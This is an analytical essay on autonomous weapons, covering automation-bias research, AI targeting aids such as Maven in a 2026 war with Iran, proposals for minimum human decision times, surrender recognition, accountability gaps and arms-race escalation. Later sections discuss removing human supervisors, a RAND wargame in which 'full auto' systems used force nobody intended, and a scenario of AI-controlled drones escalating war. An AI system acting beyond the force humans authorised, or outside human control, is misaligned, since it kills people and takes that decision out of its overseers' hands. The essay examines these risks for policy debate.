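Researchers cannot measure how common automation bias is from accidents alone, because nobody investigates the alarms that crews handle correctly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

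People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little were the most likely to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, operators given a short introduction to AI could be worse at supervising it than operators given none.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study, and they trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

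This evidence is encouraging but limited. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The public had answered about two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education helps, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets also took the survey for a little course credit, with a median time of 12 minutes, which is very different from having one minute to decide whether a missile is about to kill you.

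More worryingly, a review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore weaken human supervision. Suppose an old program picks the wrong target in 100 of 1,000 attacks and the operator catches half of these errors, leaving 50. A better program is wrong only 20 times, but she has come to trust it and catches only two, so 18 remain. The attacks are much safer overall, although she prevents far fewer errors than before.

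People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Teaching operators only to doubt the machine risks more mistakes like this.

### AI targeting aids in the Iran war

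Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that in the 2026 war against Iran, Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped them strike thousands of targets. Before the war, an American corps using Maven needed twenty people to match a 2003 targeting cell of more than two thousand. ARI cites reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude.

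Maven's use in Iran is relevant because a human who approves targets rapidly might add very little to the software's choice. Maven is a decision aid, however, so its use there is not direct evidence about weapons that no human can recall.

The strike on the school in Minab has become the main example of this worry, but the use of Maven in the campaign does not establish that Maven caused the strike. ARI mentions targeting errors in the war without tracing any to software. In March, a group of senators wrote to Pete Hegseth demanding answers about the school and other civilian casualties. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, a general warning rather than a finding about Minab.

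AI software might have proposed the building for the strike, or ranked an old entry highly. It might also have had no direct role but sped up the campaign so much that reviewers had less time for each target. Jack Shanahan suspects that people failed to update a database, which could happen in a slow war without AI. To find out which happened, investigators would need to know who or what nominated the target and what the reviewers looked at before they approved it.

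Kahn and colleagues think that the way Israel used Lavender, a program that produced targets in the war in Gaza, reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders who set that threshold mattered more than any automation bias in the officers who checked the targets. Early reports said that these officers had only seconds to check targets, but Kahn and colleagues consider this probably wrong.

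### Four ways to improve supervision

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the West Point results give it some support. Hawley's team built a demonstration course in which Patriot operators practised difficult cases under expert instructors. The course went well, and the Army made more training equipment available to units but largely ignored the new way of teaching. The main difficulty is that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, and the Army usually moves them on sooner. The extreme situations in which a supervisor matters most are also hard to rehearse. Hawley wrote in 2017 that when a test departed from its script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

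Engineers can also improve the controls. After the war they gave the Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This is clearer than putting launchers on standby, where an order to ready the launchers could also make them fire. But consent takes time, and Hawley accepts that a crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles may need the machine to act largely alone. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force went further and forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley says the order in effect removed the Patriots from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission.

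Giving each operator fewer weapons would reduce the queues in the earlier workload example, but cutting the number from 40 munitions to ten would require four times as many operators. It would help less with keeping operators attentive, because someone watching a few quiet munitions might get bored just as the Patriot crews did during long hours in which nothing happened.

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI bases the number partly on a laboratory study of automated driving. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven.

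The proposed five-second minimum would hinder many attacks only slightly. The Hornet drone covers about 280 metres in five seconds, so its software would have to request approval that much earlier. The benefit may be small too. Recognising traffic on a road is easier than working out whether a truck is carrying soldiers. ARI says that the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry, which had the witness statements, put it at about a minute. The crew made the wrong decision even with about twelve times the proposed minimum.

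The rule would also need to specify how the five seconds apply when several munitions request approval at once. If 40 requests arrive together and their five-second periods run simultaneously, a single operator has an eighth of a second for each. If she gets five seconds for each in turn, the requests queue, as in the workload example. A munition with no link could not send a request, so for weapons that cannot be recalled, the proposal would work as a ban that commanders could waive.

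ARI acknowledges that a delay does not guarantee real oversight, and it also wants AI systems certified before the Pentagon buys them. The delay still seems useful as a minimum requirement, because no training can help an operator who has half a second to intervene.

### Keeping the veto or removing the human

Anyone who argues that a human veto makes an autonomous weapon acceptable should have to show that operators use the veto well. That would mean testing real crews under time pressure, with errors planted among many correct identifications. Hawley observed that officials claimed to have "positive human control" over air defences even if this meant little more than someone being present at the console. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

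But this is a weak argument for taking the crew away. The Tornado met all the computer's criteria for a hostile missile, so a Patriot without a crew would presumably have fired as well. Someone who wants to remove the supervisor needs to compare the machine alone with the machine under a supervisor, as Shanahan's argument requires. The *Vincennes* case suggests that the machine alone might sometimes do better. A supervisor could also do harm indirectly, if designers and commanders took less care because they expected her to catch their mistakes.

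Automation bias also matters less for some kinds of recall than for others. An operator needs only an order and a working link to call off a munition because of a ceasefire, but she must stay alert and doubt what she sees to notice that the software has mistaken a bus for a tank. Commanders can also learn from one mistake before the next attack. The standby order after the first Patriot shootdown was a bad fix, but the Air Force's ban after the second stopped the batteries from firing independently.

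## Would it still be wrong if the machine made fewer mistakes?

Suppose engineers built a weapon that made fewer mistakes than the best supervised crew. People whose only objection to autonomous weapons is their accuracy would have to accept it, while people with other objections would object as much as before. Jack Shanahan would remove humans once a weapon has proved itself, but proof of accuracy would not answer those other objections.

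One case helps to separate the objections. A commander checks that no civilians are nearby, then releases a loitering munition over a line of enemy trenches. The munition is programmed to attack anyone in enemy uniform, and it has no radio. Forty minutes later, ten soldiers leave a trench without their rifles and walk towards her army's lines with their hands up. She can see them through binoculars but can't call the munition off, and it kills them.

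All ten were lawful targets when she launched the weapon, but no longer were by the time they died. Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight), including soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender. *Targeting people* (2019), by the organisation Article 36, adds that armies may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The commander had no such policy and would gladly have taken prisoners. But DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides a surrender into an attempt, its processing and its completion, and the ten soldiers never got beyond the attempt.

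### What better technology could fix

In 2016 Human Rights Watch argued that machines would have great difficulty telling an active soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. Better sensors would not be enough, because people show their intentions through tone of voice, facial expression and body language, which other humans understand partly by identifying with the person. Human Rights Watch argued that judging proportionality would be even harder. The usual test is whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack, which depends on conditions at the time, and no programmer could foresee every situation in which a weapon would have to weigh deaths against military gain.

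These are predictions about technology, and they could be wrong. Heller thinks the law requires much less mind-reading than critics assume. A soldier is a lawful target because of his uniform, whatever he is feeling, and he gains protection by doing something that armies recognise as surrender. On land he usually lays down his weapon and raises his hands. An aircrew waggles the wings, and a ship's crew lowers the flag. Software could learn to recognise a short list of actions like these.

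In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow expects recognising surrender to be harder. The signs vary between countries and types of unit, and a machine would have to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. Soldiers could also fake a surrender. If the munition spares everyone with raised hands, enemy soldiers could raise theirs whenever it appears and pick up their rifles once it has gone. Heller replies that human soldiers fall for this trick too, or it would have died out long ago, and that a machine with no life to protect could wait longer before firing.

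The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Sparrow accepts that a machine could in principle recognise surrender. In 2015 he thought this might take several decades, but vision software has improved a great deal since then.

Heller also concedes that machines will not match people in every situation. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller expects software to do at least as well as the soldier if the guns look like toys, but he thinks a human would be better at seeing that the children are playing if the guns look real and the mother doesn't shout anything that explains them. He also accepts that machines will struggle to judge how much military advantage a strike would bring.

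Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, doubts that more data will close this gap in close combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in one place. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He would have welcomed software that flagged contradictions in what he was hearing, but he still wants a person to make the decision because he thinks AI calculates and does not judge. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story is weak evidence that human judgment is reliable, since he had every advantage he could ask for and still got it wrong. It is better evidence for keeping a person accountable, because he told his commander at once that the decision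 and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done.

If the only objection to the munition is its poor performance, then a defect caused the ten deaths. With software that reliably recognised raised hands, the munition would not have killed the soldiers, and the commander would not have needed a way to recall it.

Human Rights Watch also worries that armies rarely keep a weapon to the narrow uses that first justified it, a problem that better software would not fix. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe lawful attacks on isolated targets in deserts, but armies then used these weapons in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. In the same way, an army might approve an autonomous munition for use on empty trenches and later use it over a town.

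### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks the performance of these weapons will eventually be a reason to use them. Frightened soldiers shoot too early, and angry ones take revenge. A robot feels neither fear nor anger, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire or even let the enemy destroy it. Arkin proposes translating the law of war and each mission's orders into limits on the robot's actions. An "ethical governor" would block any action that broke those limits. Heller notes that changing the permanent limits would require two-key permission.

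Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Another estimate, for Afghanistan alone, is 50 per cent. A better sensor might prevent such deaths, but compassion cannot, because the soldier doesn't realise that he is killing a civilian. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare.

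Arkin's argument is less convincing for deliberate killings. A governor helps only if the army that installs it wants to obey the law. A government planning a massacre would leave it out and have a weapon that would carry out any order. Heller answers that soldiers seem to carry out illegal orders more often than they disobey them. He may be right, but even occasional refusals have some value.

Settling Arkin's case requires first deciding how good a robot must be. Sparrow describes three possible standards for recognising surrender. The robot might have to match what soldiers actually do, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or be nearly perfect. Suppose that out of 1,000 groups who try to surrender, ordinary troops wrongly attack 60 and conscientious troops wrongly attack 20. A robot that wrongly attacks 40 would save 20 groups if it replaced the ordinary troops, but it would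 meet only the lowest standard. Arkin defends that standard. Sparrow does not choose among the three, but he argues that anyone who bases the rule on the rights of the people surrendering should demand at least the middle one, because an army owes those people no less when it sends a robot than when it sends soldiers.

It would be very hard to count how often attempts to surrender fail in real combat, because many of the people who could best describe them were killed. A fair test would show soldiers and software the same scenes under pressure. It would have to include some false surrenders, because otherwise a robot could get a perfect score by never attacking anyone.

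The answer also depends on whom the robot is compared with. Arkin's robot has the clearest advantage over an infantryman who fears for his life. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, points out that remote control also takes soldiers out of danger, without letting a machine decide whom to kill. And if software is better than people at recognising surrender, it could advise them instead of replacing them. The fair comparison is therefore often with a drone crew that uses the same software.

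That option disappears when the enemy jams the link. The alternative is then whatever else the army would use, which might be artillery, and a shell cannot recognise a surrender. So Arkin's argument may be strongest for the weapons that worry people most. In the surrender case, he could say that the ten deaths count against this munition but not against all weapons beyond recall. If shelling the trench or storming it with infantry would have killed more people who were trying to surrender, the munition was still the better choice.

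### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Asaro thinks this comparison misses the point, because whether a machine should make life-and-death decisions is a separate question from whether it could make them well enough. He compares killing in war with a trial, where a defendant has a right to be heard by people who can interpret the rules, ask whether they fit his case and consider an appeal. A program would not give him that, even if its verdicts were more accurate. Asaro argues that the law of war similarly requires attackers to consider the lives they are about to take, and that only a human can do so. Every use of lethal force would then need an informed human decision.

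Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument about dignity. In passages that Heller quotes, Heyns wrote that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use force, even if a machine would be more accurate. Letting a machine decide might mean treating the victim as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots likewise objects that these weapons reduce people to data points. The munition over the trenches identifies each soldier by how closely a pattern of pixels matches a stored pattern.

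On this view, the surrender changes little. If the munition had killed the ten soldiers a minute after release, while they still held their rifles, no human would have considered their deaths either. Surrendering gave them legal protection, but killing them earlier would have offended their dignity just as much. The argument also has little force when no people are under attack, as when a Phalanx shoots down a missile.

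Heller has several replies. One is that the munition only carries out a rule, such as firing if an image matches with a probability above 95 per cent, and that the person who launched it decided to kill whoever fits the rule.

Another argument is that weapons already in accepted use also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, attacks any submarine it finds within range, and the CAPTOR mine did much the same. Soldiers fire at places where the enemy might be, to see whether anyone fires back. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the people below.

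He also accuses critics of comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, controls his anger and thinks about the value of each life. Real soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive. Killing from a distance may trouble people even less, and he cites studies that found far lower rates of post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. Victims usually cannot tell whether a human or a machine fired at them, and some might prefer an accurate machine that doesn't hate them.

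The comparison with older weapons requires critics to judge those weapons by the same standard, and some already do. In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) finds anti-personnel mines immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Most states have joined a treaty banning those mines, so the world does not simply accept killing without deliberation. Bombs are harder for the critics to explain. They could say that someone chose the building shortly before the crew bombed it, whereas the commander of the munition made the last decision forty minutes before the soldiers died. Although this is only a difference of degree, it is a large one.

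The point about imaginary soldiers works better against Human Rights Watch than against Asaro. Human Rights Watch claims that humans perform better, so it matters a great deal how they really perform. Asaro's claim is about what an attacker owes the people he might kill, and soldiers still owe it even when they fail to give it. In the same way, defendants have a right to a hearing even though some judges are careless.

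Heller admits that nobody can refute the purest form of the dignity argument, because it rests on a conviction that death by machine is so degrading that avoiding it matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths. Few people seem to hold this conviction without limits, though. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to autonomous weapons because machines cannot act for the right reasons, but they accept that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh this objection. Even Heyns wrote that if robots could obey the law better than humans, there could be an obligation to use them. Dignity is therefore a strong reason to reject a machine that makes slightly fewer mistakes than people, but perhaps not one that makes a tenth as many.

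### Mercy and easier wars

Humans can also spare people whom the law allows them to kill. At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers had in their sights a German soldier who was too busy enjoying the spring weather to notice that he was exposed. They decided to frighten him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller sympathises with the sergeant, and adds that such mercy is rare and that an army could not allow much of it, since a spared soldier may kill someone later.

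An autonomous weapon would presumably have shot the German. It seems a real loss if nobody can ever choose to spare someone as those soldiers did, but it is hard to say how many mistaken deaths would be worth accepting to keep that choice. The soldiers in the surrender case did not need mercy, because the law already protected them.

A different objection becomes stronger as the weapons improve. Voters turn against wars when their own soldiers die, and experiments suggest that foreign civilian deaths also reduce their support. Accurate machines that fight in place of soldiers would reduce both kinds of death, so democratic governments might go to war more readily. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection, but he points out that it applies equally to bombers and long-range rockets, and that a ban would also deny the weapons to a country defending itself.

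### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Greater accuracy alone would not solve the separate problem of responsibility. Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His example is an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that, unlike the munition over the trenches, understands that soldiers have surrendered and bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He considers three parties who might be blamed.

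The programmer may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the aircraft also learns from experience, it may make choices she could neither predict nor control, and blaming her for them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

The commander took a risk when he launched the aircraft, as an artillery officer does when he fires a shell. Sparrow accepts this comparison if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish an officer for its choices.

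Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment must involve suffering that people take seriously. If engineers built a machine that could suffer this way, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending a machine instead.

The army therefore wrongs the victims if it blames nobody, but may wrong the commander if it blames him. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves.

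Sparrow's well-known argument applies to fewer weapons than one might expect. He wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The munition in the surrender case has no aims of its own, so he would presumably hold the commander responsible. His 2015 paper distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash" by how much they can do independently between release and impact. If a weapon strikes within seconds, the person who launches it can check for signs of surrender first. It is much less clear that she can do this for a weapon that searches for forty minutes.

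### Commanders, states and volunteers

Criminal law is poorly suited to holding people responsible for what a weapon does once no human can recall it. A war crime normally requires intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. Human Rights Watch expects commanders, programmers and manufacturers to escape conviction in most cases because they did not intend or foresee what the weapon did. The doctrine of command responsibility makes a superior guilty if she knew or should have known about her subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It would not help much here, because a machine cannot commit a crime or be punished, and a commander with no communications link to it cannot stop it.

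Heller agrees that the doctrine does not cover a machine subordinate. It does cover the people who program and launch the machine, and a court can convict their superior without knowing which of them was to blame. More importantly, he argues that ordinary weapons leave the same gap. If a soldier fires a rocket at an ammunition depot and it kills dozens of civilians who arrived while it was in the air, he has committed no crime. The question is then whether autonomous weapons would cause more such deaths than human soldiers do. After the first incident, an officer would also find it hard to claim that she didn't know what the weapon might do.

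The rocket is a good comparison for a short flight. Over forty minutes of fighting, however, an experienced officer should expect a surrender. If she knows that her munition cannot recognise one, the deaths look less like bad luck and more like the result of a risk she chose to impose on others. Who should answer for them depends on what an investigation finds.

| Finding | Who could answer for the ten deaths |
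|---|---|
| The commander expected a surrender and knew that the software ignored raised hands | The commander, and perhaps a superior who knew and let her launch |
| The developers knew about the flaw and hid it | The developers |
| Senior officers knew about the flaw and told commanders to use the munition against troops anyway | The senior officers, at least morally |
| The software almost always recognised surrender in tests but failed this time | Probably no individual |

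Most of these findings leave no gap in responsibility, but the last one does. With better software, there would be fewer wrongful deaths, but a larger share of them would be nobody's fault.

Even then, the state can be held responsible. Under the first Additional Protocol, it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. In practice, the soldiers' families would struggle to collect it. Human Rights Watch points out that sovereign immunity generally protects governments from such lawsuits, and that American law also protects contractors who build a weapon to the government's specifications. A government could agree to pay the families without anyone having to prove fault, but then nobody would have admitted to wronging them.

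Some philosophers would instead decide before launch who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office. Punishing this person would be less unfair because he volunteered. But he might have had no influence over the launch, and it is doubtful whether an army can make someone responsible just by appointing him to take the blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility on people in the existing chain of command. This seems more promising, because they do make decisions about the weapon.

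### Miller's collective responsibility

Seumas Miller (2025) develops the idea of shared responsibility furthest. He describes a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb. Analysts confirm the report from drone video, their commander orders a strike, and an operator fires. Each does one part of the job to achieve a shared end. Each is responsible for that part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

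The same would apply to an autonomous weapon. If politicians, commanders, designers and manufacturers knew or should have known that it might kill the wrong people, they share responsibility when it does. Miller wants armed forces to write these duties into people's jobs in advance, so that they can discipline or prosecute those who neglect them. Commanders would face heavier penalties than their subordinates, and a whole unit could be liable. The responsibility gap would then be a fault in how armed forces are organised, and they could correct it.

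This doesn't identify anyone to blame if everyone did their job well and the software still failed. But Miller distinguishes being responsible from deserving blame. The commander and the developers could owe the families an explanation and have a duty to fix the munition without deserving punishment. That would meet much of Sparrow's demand that somebody answer for the deaths.

Miller concludes that states should prohibit weapons with humans out of the loop, even with these duties in place. He argues that machines cannot recognise innocence or act for moral reasons. They can only follow substitutes, such as a rule to shoot people who carry weapons and wear light blue uniforms, provided nobody else is close. He thinks it unlikely that any substitute will ever match the judgment of a competent and conscientious soldier, so humans must keep control. He also finds it very difficult to see why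 anyone would design a weapon that no human could override. This is the weakest part of his argument. One reason to design such a weapon is that it is harder to jam without a radio, as the Zaporizhzhia attack showed.

He is more lenient about weapons with humans on the loop, which he thinks may be acceptable in three kinds of situation:

- The operator has enough time and information to judge every attack and stop it if necessary.
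- There are too many attackers to judge one by one, but the operator can stop the whole process at any moment. His example is a warship under attack by a squadron of crewed aircraft, with no civilians nearby.
- A single attacker leaves no time for an informed judgment, although the operator could physically press the button. An example is a suicide pilot who is about to drop a hugely destructive bomb on a city.

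Miller prefers weapons that need approval for each attack wherever they would work, and regards the warship and suicide pilot cases as moral dilemmas whose answers may vary. The suicide pilot case is harder for his theory because the operator has a veto but cannot use it sensibly, so the justification for the weapon is the danger to the city. If that danger can justify a weapon with a useless veto, it isn't obvious why an equal danger could never justify one with no veto.

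His prohibition would prevent the surrender case, since the commander should never have released a munition she could not override. With a working link and enough time, she would have seen the raised hands and stopped the attack. But a veto does not always protect people who surrender. Suppose one pilot in the squadron attacking the warship waggles his wings to give up. Miller does not require a separate judgment about each attacker, so the operator may have to choose between shutting down the ship's whole defence and letting the gun kill the pilot. That pilot might be no safer than the ten soldiers, even though a human is on the loop with a working switch.

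## Does military competition push humans out?

A ban on weapons that no human can override would work only if armed forces thought they could safely obey it. Many people in defence doubt that they could. They argue that an army that waits for people to approve its attacks will lose to one that doesn't, so armies will stop requiring human approval, whatever anyone would prefer.

Robert Work made an early version of this argument in 2016, while he was deputy secretary of defense. He warned that the United States might face a rival more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. He expected authoritarian governments to be drawn to full automation because they distrust their own people. He said the United States would delegate such authority only where events moved faster than humans could react.

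Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) write in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it* that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, forecast in October 2026 that by 2030 armies would have AI staff officers and the beginnings of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems", according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). He imagines sensors feeding a central command system that directs the weapons with little or no human involvement.

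### The argument step by step

1. Software can select and attack a target faster than a person can approve the attack.
2. Armies will have far more weapons than people to supervise them.
3. A weapon that needs approval stops working when the enemy jams its link.
4. A force that needs approval will therefore lose to a similar force that doesn't.
5. Each government expects its rivals to realise this, and cannot check whether they are holding back.
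6. Each government therefore removes its supervisors first, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

Frank Sauer, a German political scientist who wants binding rules on these weapons, accepts much of this. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), he calls speed arguably the main motive for weapon autonomy. He also supports the fifth step, because nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input.

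But the sixth step doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose two countries, X and Y, each decide whether to keep human supervisors. A country that removes them while its rival keeps them gains a military advantage worth *A*, and its rival loses the same amount. Each country that removes its supervisors also adds a risk of accidental war, and this risk reduces the result for both countries by *R*. The table shows the result for X, with made-up numbers.

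| What the countries do | Result for X | If *A* = 5 and *R* = 2 | If *A* = 5 and *R* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep supervisors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only X removes them | *A* − *R* | 3 | −1 |
| Only Y removes them | −*A* − *R* | −7 | −11 |
| Both remove them | −2*R* | −4 | −12 |

If *R* is 2, X does better by removing its supervisors whatever Y does. The same is true for Y, so both remove their supervisors and end up at −4, when they could have had 0 by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what Petraeus and Work fear. If *R* is 6, X does better by keeping its supervisors even if Y has removed its own. The race happens only if *A* is greater than *R*.

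Nobody can measure well how much human supervision raises the risk of losing a battle or lowers the risk of accidental war, and armies may misjudge both. An officer can easily picture losing tomorrow's battle, while accidental war is an unlikely disaster that other people would have to manage. So a country might remove its human supervisors even when keeping them would be safer.

### What the three powers are buying

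On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the American armed forces. The Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is looking for AI-driven systems that cost less than conventional weapons (Reuters, 2026, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

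The Pentagon's Replicator programme was meant to field thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 but delivered only hundreds, according to Hvylya's *Pentagon's Replicator Program Promises Thousands of Autonomous Systems, Delivers Only Hundreds*, which summarises an essay by Petraeus and Flanagan. They put American production at 300,000 to 400,000 drones a year, against about 3.5 million in Ukraine in 2025. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, still says that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot", TechSpot reports.

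Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to CSIS. These figures are stronger evidence of scale than of autonomy, because a drone can fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 are better evidence that Russia is interested in removing the operator.

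China's programme is harder to assess. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and very large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but observers could learn little from the parade about whether people or machines would select their targets. American planners worry about the quantity of weapons China is producing, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes growing American interest in cheap uncrewed systems as a way to offset China's rate of military production.

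Militaries are clearly racing to buy uncrewed weapons, but there is much less public evidence that they are racing to remove human control from them. That may change. CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) describes weapons that search for their own targets as only a small technical step away, and predicts that competition will probably end in war "executed at machine speed and beyond human control."

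### How autonomous forces could escalate

Suppose two rival navies have uncrewed vessels patrolling the same sea. One vessel's navigation fails and it strays towards the other fleet, whose software classifies it as an attacker and sinks it. The first fleet has orders to destroy anything that fires on it, so it sinks the vessel responsible and damages a crewed ship nearby. The second fleet's software then responds to that attack. The fleets are now fighting because each machine followed its instructions, even though no leader decided to fight.

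Such an exchange grows if each shot provokes more than one new shot on average. If the average is *k*, the *n*th round of responses has *k*ⁿ shots. If a round takes 30 seconds and leaders need ten minutes to find out what is happening, 20 rounds pass before they can act. The exchange dies out after about five shots in total if *k* is 0.8, but if *k* is 1.3, the twentieth round alone has about 190 shots, unless the fleets run out of ammunition first.

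Designers can lower *k*, for instance by letting a vessel defend itself but requiring a human order for any retaliation. But they can't measure *k* in advance, because it also depends on the rival's software, which is secret, so even very thorough testing would cover only their own side's software.

Sauer compares this danger to automated trading. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's moves, and the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 9 per cent within minutes. It recovered in less than an hour (Keating 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*). American regulators later found that prices had begun to recover after the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds.

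Comparing autonomous weapons to trading programs is useful but has limits. Exchanges can stop all the programs trading on them at once, but no shared authority can stop two hostile navies. Exchanges also cancelled some of the worst trades afterwards, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone. In other ways weapons are less dangerous than trading software. A program can place thousands of orders in a second, but a drone has to fly to its target and can usually explode only once. A local clash also becomes a wider war only if someone sends more forces or has already given the machines permission to use them.

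*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes what could happen if governments did give that permission. In its scenario, tens of millions of drones are under almost complete AI control, with "red lines" in their code. Crossing one line triggers a response that crosses another, until the war kills almost everyone. This seems a remote possibility today, but it shows why the machines' authority to escalate matters more than how fast each one reacts.

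### What happens in wargames

RAND, an American research institute, explored these dangers through a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, describes the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China dominated the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to equally fast escalation.

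In the game, players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. In one case, according to a passage that Sauer quotes, systems on "full auto" then used force in a situation that nobody had anticipated, when the humans had not intended to use any. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but the fighting went on to kill people, and Wong says the game was different after that.

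RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than humans at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. These findings came from an exploratory game with imaginary technology. The game shows that people can persuade themselves to hand over control during a crisis, but not how often this would happen.

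More recent players have been more cautious. In autumn 2025, Keating took part in a game run by Stanford's Hoover Institution. His group played China's military leaders during a crisis over Taiwan. They could switch on an AI hub that coordinated their ships' defences and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. They used it but insisted on giving the final order to fire. All the other groups also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

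The hub malfunctioned anyway and killed American soldiers, which brought the two countries close to war. The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often a human would fail to stop one. The players' choice is more informative because, according to the competition argument, people under this much pressure will let the machine fire, and none of these groups did. But the players were Washington staffers and policy experts in a conference room, and admirals who were losing ships might have chosen differently.

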